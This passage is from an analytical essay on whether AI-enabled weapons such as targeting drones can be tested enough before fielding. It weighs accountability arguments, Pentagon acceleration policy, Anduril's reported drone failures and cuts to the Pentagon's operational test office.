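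The developers can fairly reply that they couldn't test everything. The Pentagon's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. This excuses a team that tested the most dangerous conditions first and restricted the drone's use in untested ones, but not a team that fielded it as though it had passed in every condition.

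Delay can also lead to deaths. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a counter-drone system, and allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The policy is reasonable for tested conditions. But summer test flights can't show that the risk is low in snow, so an interim approval based on them should exclude use in snow.

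Courts and inquiries should compare a team's list of conditions with the one a competent team would have made, based on published guidebooks, earlier incidents and interviews with crews. If they judged teams by their own lists, a team that wrote down fewer conditions would be held responsible for fewer failures. A team that honestly lists conditions it has not tested should be judged more favourably than one that avoids gaps in its testing by keeping its list short.

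### A failure that nobody listed

Suppose the drone fires at a civilian car because of a kind of reflection that no tester had listed. If another programme had already reported the problem, the team should probably have known about it, and the case is much like the snow example. If nobody had thought of it, it makes no sense to blame the testers for not testing it.

Some duties remain even then, because they don't depend on knowing the cause. A drone that can't finish an attack within its commander's limits has to break off, whatever caused the error. If it flew on for 20 kilometres after losing its target and then hit the car, the designers are at fault for the missing limit, though not for failing to foresee the reflection. Once an army learns of the failure, it can foresee a repeat, so if it flies the same drone unchanged the next week, it is in the same position as the army that ignored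 the trucks.

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons can leave nobody to blame, because neither the programmers nor the commander could control what the machine would do, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. Sparrow's argument is much weaker for known unknowns than for failures that nobody listed. He concedes that if makers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility can pass to those who decide to use it.

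Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that societies already accept a tolerance for failure in engineered things such as bridges. If officials set a fair tolerance for a weapon and the weapon meets it, a death within that tolerance may be nobody's fault. If the weapon doesn't meet it, the people who built or approved the weapon are to blame. Their answer depends on a measured error rate, which is missing for conditions that nobody tested.

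*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual acted wrongly. This would cover unlisted failures without having to claim that someone should have foreseen them. States are already responsible when their forces violate the law of war, but a state whose soldiers took every feasible precaution may not have broken that law. Strict liability would make the state pay in such cases, and it would give armies a reason to look for unlisted failures. The difficulty is that states would have to agree to it.

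These questions may become more pressing as armies give AI a larger role in targeting. Revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An inquiry can ask an officer who approves each target what they checked, but an officer monitoring hundreds of automatic decisions can check very few of them, so more of the responsibility would fall on the people who tested the software, set its limits and approved its release.

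## Whether testing before deployment can be enough

Military testers, the Pentagon's current leaders and critics of autonomous weapons disagree about whether an army can test a machine learning system enough before fielding it. All accept that some failures will appear only in use. They differ mainly over how often such failures will happen and whether they would do more harm than fighting without the system.

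### Inevitable failure

Holland Michel's case that autonomous systems will surprise their users runs roughly as follows:

1. To perform as desired, a system must collect data that match the data on which developers built and tested it.
2. War is harsh, changeable and full of deception, so it varies more than any dataset.
3. Nobody can test all of that variation.
4. So every such system will at some point fail in a way that nobody predicted.

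Premise 1 is too strong if it means that any mismatch ruins performance. The radar recogniser SARATR-X lost about 7 points when the frequency band changed, but 77 when the scene changed. UNIDIR's summary of the study also makes a weaker claim, that people can't always expect a system to do as well in use as in tests. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much worse the system will do, which only stress curves for that system can show.

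One could object to premise 2 that an army needs data only from the front where it is fighting, and that Ukraine already has millions of labelled frames. The reply is that the enemy keeps changing the conditions there. An army could test this by calculating each month what share of the combinations of conditions in its new footage is missing from its training data. If the share falls from, say, 12 percent to 1 percent over six months of fighting, the training data have caught up with the conditions at the front. If it stays near 12 percent however many images the army adds, Holland Michel is right about that front. No army appears to have published such figures.

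Hardly anyone disputes premise 3, but people disagree over whether testers can infer how a learned model behaves between the conditions they test, the way testers do for aircraft. To check this for a particular model, testers could pick 50 untested conditions at random from the operating envelope, record the score they expect in each, and then test the model in them. If nearly all the predictions are close, inference works for that model, though that may change if the enemy does something new.

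The conclusion is probably true, but it could hold at very different failure rates. An army could reasonably use a drone that fails unpredictably once in 10,000 missions but ground one that fails once in ten.

### From failure to restriction or prohibition

This conclusion justifies a restriction only with a further premise, such as that nobody should use a weapon that fails unpredictably where its failures may kill civilians. KJZZ reports that AI researchers and international organisations have long called for strict regulation of weapons that could become unpredictable. But someone could accept all four steps above and reject this premise, because artillery or tired pilots might kill more civilians than the learned system would.

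Part of that disagreement is factual. Investigators could compare wrongful strikes per 1,000 attacks on similar missions with and without the system. The rest is about how much unpredictable harm is acceptable, which testing cannot determine.

Even with the further premise, the argument supports limits on where weapons are used and what they target better than it supports a complete ban. A surprising error is much less likely to kill a civilian if it's made by a gun shooting down missiles over open sea than by a drone over a village. Some supporters of a ban believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person. That objection doesn't depend on data failures, so a perfect test record wouldn't resolve it.

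Cummings expects undiscovered failures but opposes a ban, because the AI in weapons is the same AI that runs home devices and plans routes for airliners. This overlap is a weak objection to banning one use of a technology, since states prohibit chlorine as a weapon but let water companies buy it. It is a better reason to doubt that inspectors could verify a ban, because a model that recognises vehicles for a traffic survey may look much like one that recognises them for an attack. Cummings also points to poor participation in the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty against landmines. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

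### Bounded use

Many testers think that testing can be enough if the claims it supports stay narrow. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, write as two former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office. They argue that good tests tell commanders what worked, what failed and what to watch, and so set boundaries for use. The general argument is:

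1. Testers can measure how often a system fails in each category of condition.
2. Commanders can keep the system to conditions in which it rarely fails.
3. Weapons without machine learning fail too, and armies use them within limits.
4. So tests can justify a narrow claim, such as "good enough against vehicles on open ground in clear weather", even though nobody can foresee every failure.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that testers can measure performance only in the categories they list. Supporters reply that they claim nothing about unlisted categories. But a listed category like "clear weather" includes many conditions that nobody tested separately, such as low sun on wet ground. A second team that hadn't seen the first team's list could sample new conditions within the approved envelope and check whether the measured error rates hold.

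Premise 2 depends on commanders as much as on testers. An enemy can use jamming to push a drone outside its approved conditions, and officers in a hurry can ignore a limit, as they reportedly ignored warnings before the Minab strike. Designers can enforce some limits in software, for example by blocking attacks when the image has too little contrast. An army could also log the conditions of every attack to check whether the limits hold in practice. A fog limit is still mostly effective if crews break it on 2 percent of attacks, but it has little effect if they break it on 40 percent.

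Premise 3 is true but less reassuring than it seems. A shell's fuse fails for physical reasons, and testers can estimate the failure rate by firing enough shells. Copies of a machine learning model share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds one weakness can defeat every copy. Armies also don't always get to keep weapons that fail. More than 100 states have banned cluster munitions, partly because many of the bomblets don't explode on landing and kill civilians later. Comparing machine learning with other weapons therefore requires numbers for both, including how often failures happen together and whom they kill.

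### How far self-driving cars carry over

Self-driving cars seem to count against the first premise of bounded use. In Cummings's analysis, 83 percent of their crashes in California in 2023 were of types that developers hadn't anticipated when designing the cars, despite years of work and billions of dollars in spending.

But Cummings's figures are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, so they don't show how many crashes testing prevented. Suppose that without testing there would have been 170 crashes of the anticipated types and 83 of other types. If testing prevented 90% of the anticipated crashes, 17 would remain alongside the 83 others, which matches Cummings's proportions. Testing that prevented nothing could also leave the same proportions. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need the number of crashes per kilometre for each type, before and after developers tested for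 it.

A list of anticipated failures can omit a foreseeable one, as a 2023 crash in San Francisco shows. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise. According to Cummings, the Cruise car braked, hit her, and then moved to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. It had no sensors to detect anything under it, although its accelerometers had registered the collision. A careful team could have listed "someone under the car" as a category, since human drivers sometimes run over people and pets in this way. Pulling over, which is normally a safe default, added to her injuries.

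Self-driving cars had several advantages that weapons lack. They did most of their driving in one city, where nobody was changing the streets to defeat their sensors. Remote human operators could help when a car could not handle a situation, whereas Cummings considers weapons too fast for meaningful oversight. American companies also have to report crashes that happen while a car's autonomy is engaged, which gave Cummings crashes to count, but armies don't share such records. Schmidt and Guertin add that even a complex car is a more limited problem than joint warfare, in which systems from many contractors have to work together against an adversary.

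Some weapons have an easier task than self-driving taxis in one respect. A taxi has to deal with whatever happens on its route, while an army can send a drone into one valley for ten minutes or leave it on the ground. The percentages from California are therefore not a basis for predicting how weapons will fail. But physical trials of weapons, like road trials of taxis, probably expose failures that simulations miss, which is why Cummings wants governments to pay for test ranges. Such a range would need people who behave unpredictably, as they do on real roads.

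### Learning by fielding

Pete Hegseth made the case for speed at the National War College in November 2025. The words are in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, a transcript. The Pentagon, Hegseth said, would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". An "85% solution" that troops have today is better than a perfect one that is forever in testing, and the military and its suppliers can work towards 100 percent together. Set out in steps:

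1. Delay costs lives, because troops fight without weapons that would help them.
2. Use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. Makers can fix those failures quickly.
4. So the Pentagon should field imperfect weapons sooner.

Premise 1 is right about weapons that work. Suppose a new drone would save four soldiers a month, and further testing would delay it by six months. If an undiscovered weakness causes one death a month, fielding the drone now saves a net 18 lives over the six months. If the weakness causes five deaths a month, fielding it now loses a net six. The choice depends on the rate of these deaths, which nobody knows without some testing, so the argument favours short tests aimed at the worst failures first. The drone might also save one group of people and kill another, such as soldiers and farmers.

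It also matters how much of the delay comes from testing. Hegseth's most specific complaint was that approving a single requirements document often took more than 300 days. He also promised to remove "excessive testing oversight", but he gave no comparable figure for testing in the speech. An audit of 50 late programmes could show how many months each stage added. Schmidt and Guertin think cutting tests can even slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know.

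The phrase "85% solution," which Hegseth used for bids that don't meet every requirement, can also mislead. A drone can meet 85 percent of its requirements and still be nearly useless if one of those it misses is resistance to jamming.

### Anduril's failed trials

In November 2025, after press reports of failed trials, Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, defended the second and third premises from its own experience. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts the Wall Street Journal's report of 27 November. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when those that relied on Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped in the water. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life"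 if nobody corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. In January, a Ghost X drone had spun out of control and come down near soldiers in Germany.

Anduril answered, "We do fail … a lot," in a statement quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company accused reporters of picking a handful of setbacks from thousands of tests a year. It said it had fixed the fault in the boats before testing resumed. In another Altius trial, engineers found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and the drone flew successfully two days later.

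Anduril is right that it's hard to judge a drone from a few crashes without knowing how many flights it made. Two crashes would be a good record for a new drone over 1,000 flights but a terrible one over ten. But the company hasn't supplied the number of flights. A spokesperson told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how those flights went, and Reuters couldn't determine how many had failed.

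These trials also provide little evidence about learned models. Anduril blamed a rotor for the crash in Germany, and the published accounts don't indicate that a recognition model misinterpreted its data. Other makers have had similar trouble. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* cites a Reuters report that one drone boat crashed into another that had stalled. A source attributed the incident to software failures and human error.

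Most importantly, the failures happened in tests and exercises, so they support the case for testing. In *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, a defence of Anduril, Hart says that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield, which few testers would dispute. Wanting makers to test more is consistent with wanting officials to oversee less, but the sailors' complaint that the company had misguided them is a reason to have someone independent present at tests.

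The company's experience in Ukraine is better evidence for learning by fielding. Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war under jamming that cut many drones' effective hit rates to 10 to 15 percent. A source told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could ruin a flight plan. Anduril's spokesperson replied that everyone was having problems. Engineers worked beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost, and Anduril says the new version, Ghost X, met new performance standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests.

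Use revealed a weakness, and the maker corrected it. But jamming was already a known type of threat, and a harsh enough test might have exposed the weakness before soldiers depended on the drone. The war probably added knowledge of how strong the jamming would be. The correction also took time, as Ghost X did not reach the front until December 2023, nearly 22 months into the war. Premise 3 therefore holds for some faults and not others. Armies could measure this by recording the time from the first report of each failure to a working fix, and the harm done in between.

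Premise 2 also requires somebody to notice the failure, and crews may never learn of a tank their drone missed. Schmidt and Guertin would let front-line units try new versions alongside proven systems, in a "controlled and reversible way". This approach suits a reconnaissance drone better than a munition, because nobody can reverse a strike.

### Whether the testing gets done

Approving a system for narrow uses requires measured error rates, and learning from its use in the field requires people who record what goes wrong. American capacity for both has shrunk or remains limited. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent check on whether weapons work. His reason was that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing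 office, appoints new leader*, Military Times, 2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. People held 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office lost slightly fewer staff than posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recorded in June that the number of posts had risen back to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266.

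| | Posts | Programmes | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 126 | 265 | 2.1 |
| After the cut | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| After the partial recovery | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

The last row is calculated as if the list still had 173 programmes. The posts include administrative staff, so each person who assesses weapons has more programmes than that row shows.

The shorter list is weaker evidence of lost oversight than it looks, because Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes left it when they finished testing, merged with others or ended. Oversight of the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, is more worrying. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts there. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. They also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare,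 which matter because jamming is a common cause of failure. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies.

Defenders of the cuts can point out that the armed services have their own test teams, and that GAO found a risk of undetected problems but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. But the services may be testing less as well. In an Army article, *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops*, Mortin (2026) suggests ways for managers to limit risk as organisations "reduce full-up system testing programs".

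The Pentagon aims to adopt commercial language models within 30 days of their release. That is long enough for some tests, since a computer can put 3,000 questions to a model in a day, but too short to learn whether staff officers stop checking its answers after six months. According to War on the Rocks, the department relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent means of evaluating such models at the scale it needs. Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 repeated the 30-day mandate in June 2026 but named no office to ensure that the models are reliable and directed no money to that work. Adoption may take longer than 30 days in practice, since a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months.

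Long tests are less useful when models change quickly. For example, Cummings's February 2026 paper cites GPT-4's weaknesses in spatial reasoning and mathematics as reasons to keep generative AI out of weapons, but current models are far better at mathematics. It makes sense to test quickly and repeatedly, which takes permanent staff.

The Pentagon's division for responsible AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to Military Times's (2026) account of GAO's October report. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but it had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Hegseth said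 in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

Outsiders can now see less of the test results. On 30 July 2026, the test office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which became widely known in August. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports online.

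The worry is reasonable, but restricting old reports can't recover copies that others already have, and the watchdog group POGO has put an archive online (POGO, 2026). For new reports, the office could withhold the exact conditions in which a weapon fails and still publish how many trials it ran, how many failed and whether anyone retested the fix.

Congress could find out whether the cuts have let more defects through by having independent testers examine a random sample of the roughly 95 fast-track efforts that the office doesn't oversee. The testers would count the serious problems that the services had missed. Comparing those efforts with the 15 that the office does oversee would be misleading, because the office may have chosen the riskiest ones to watch.
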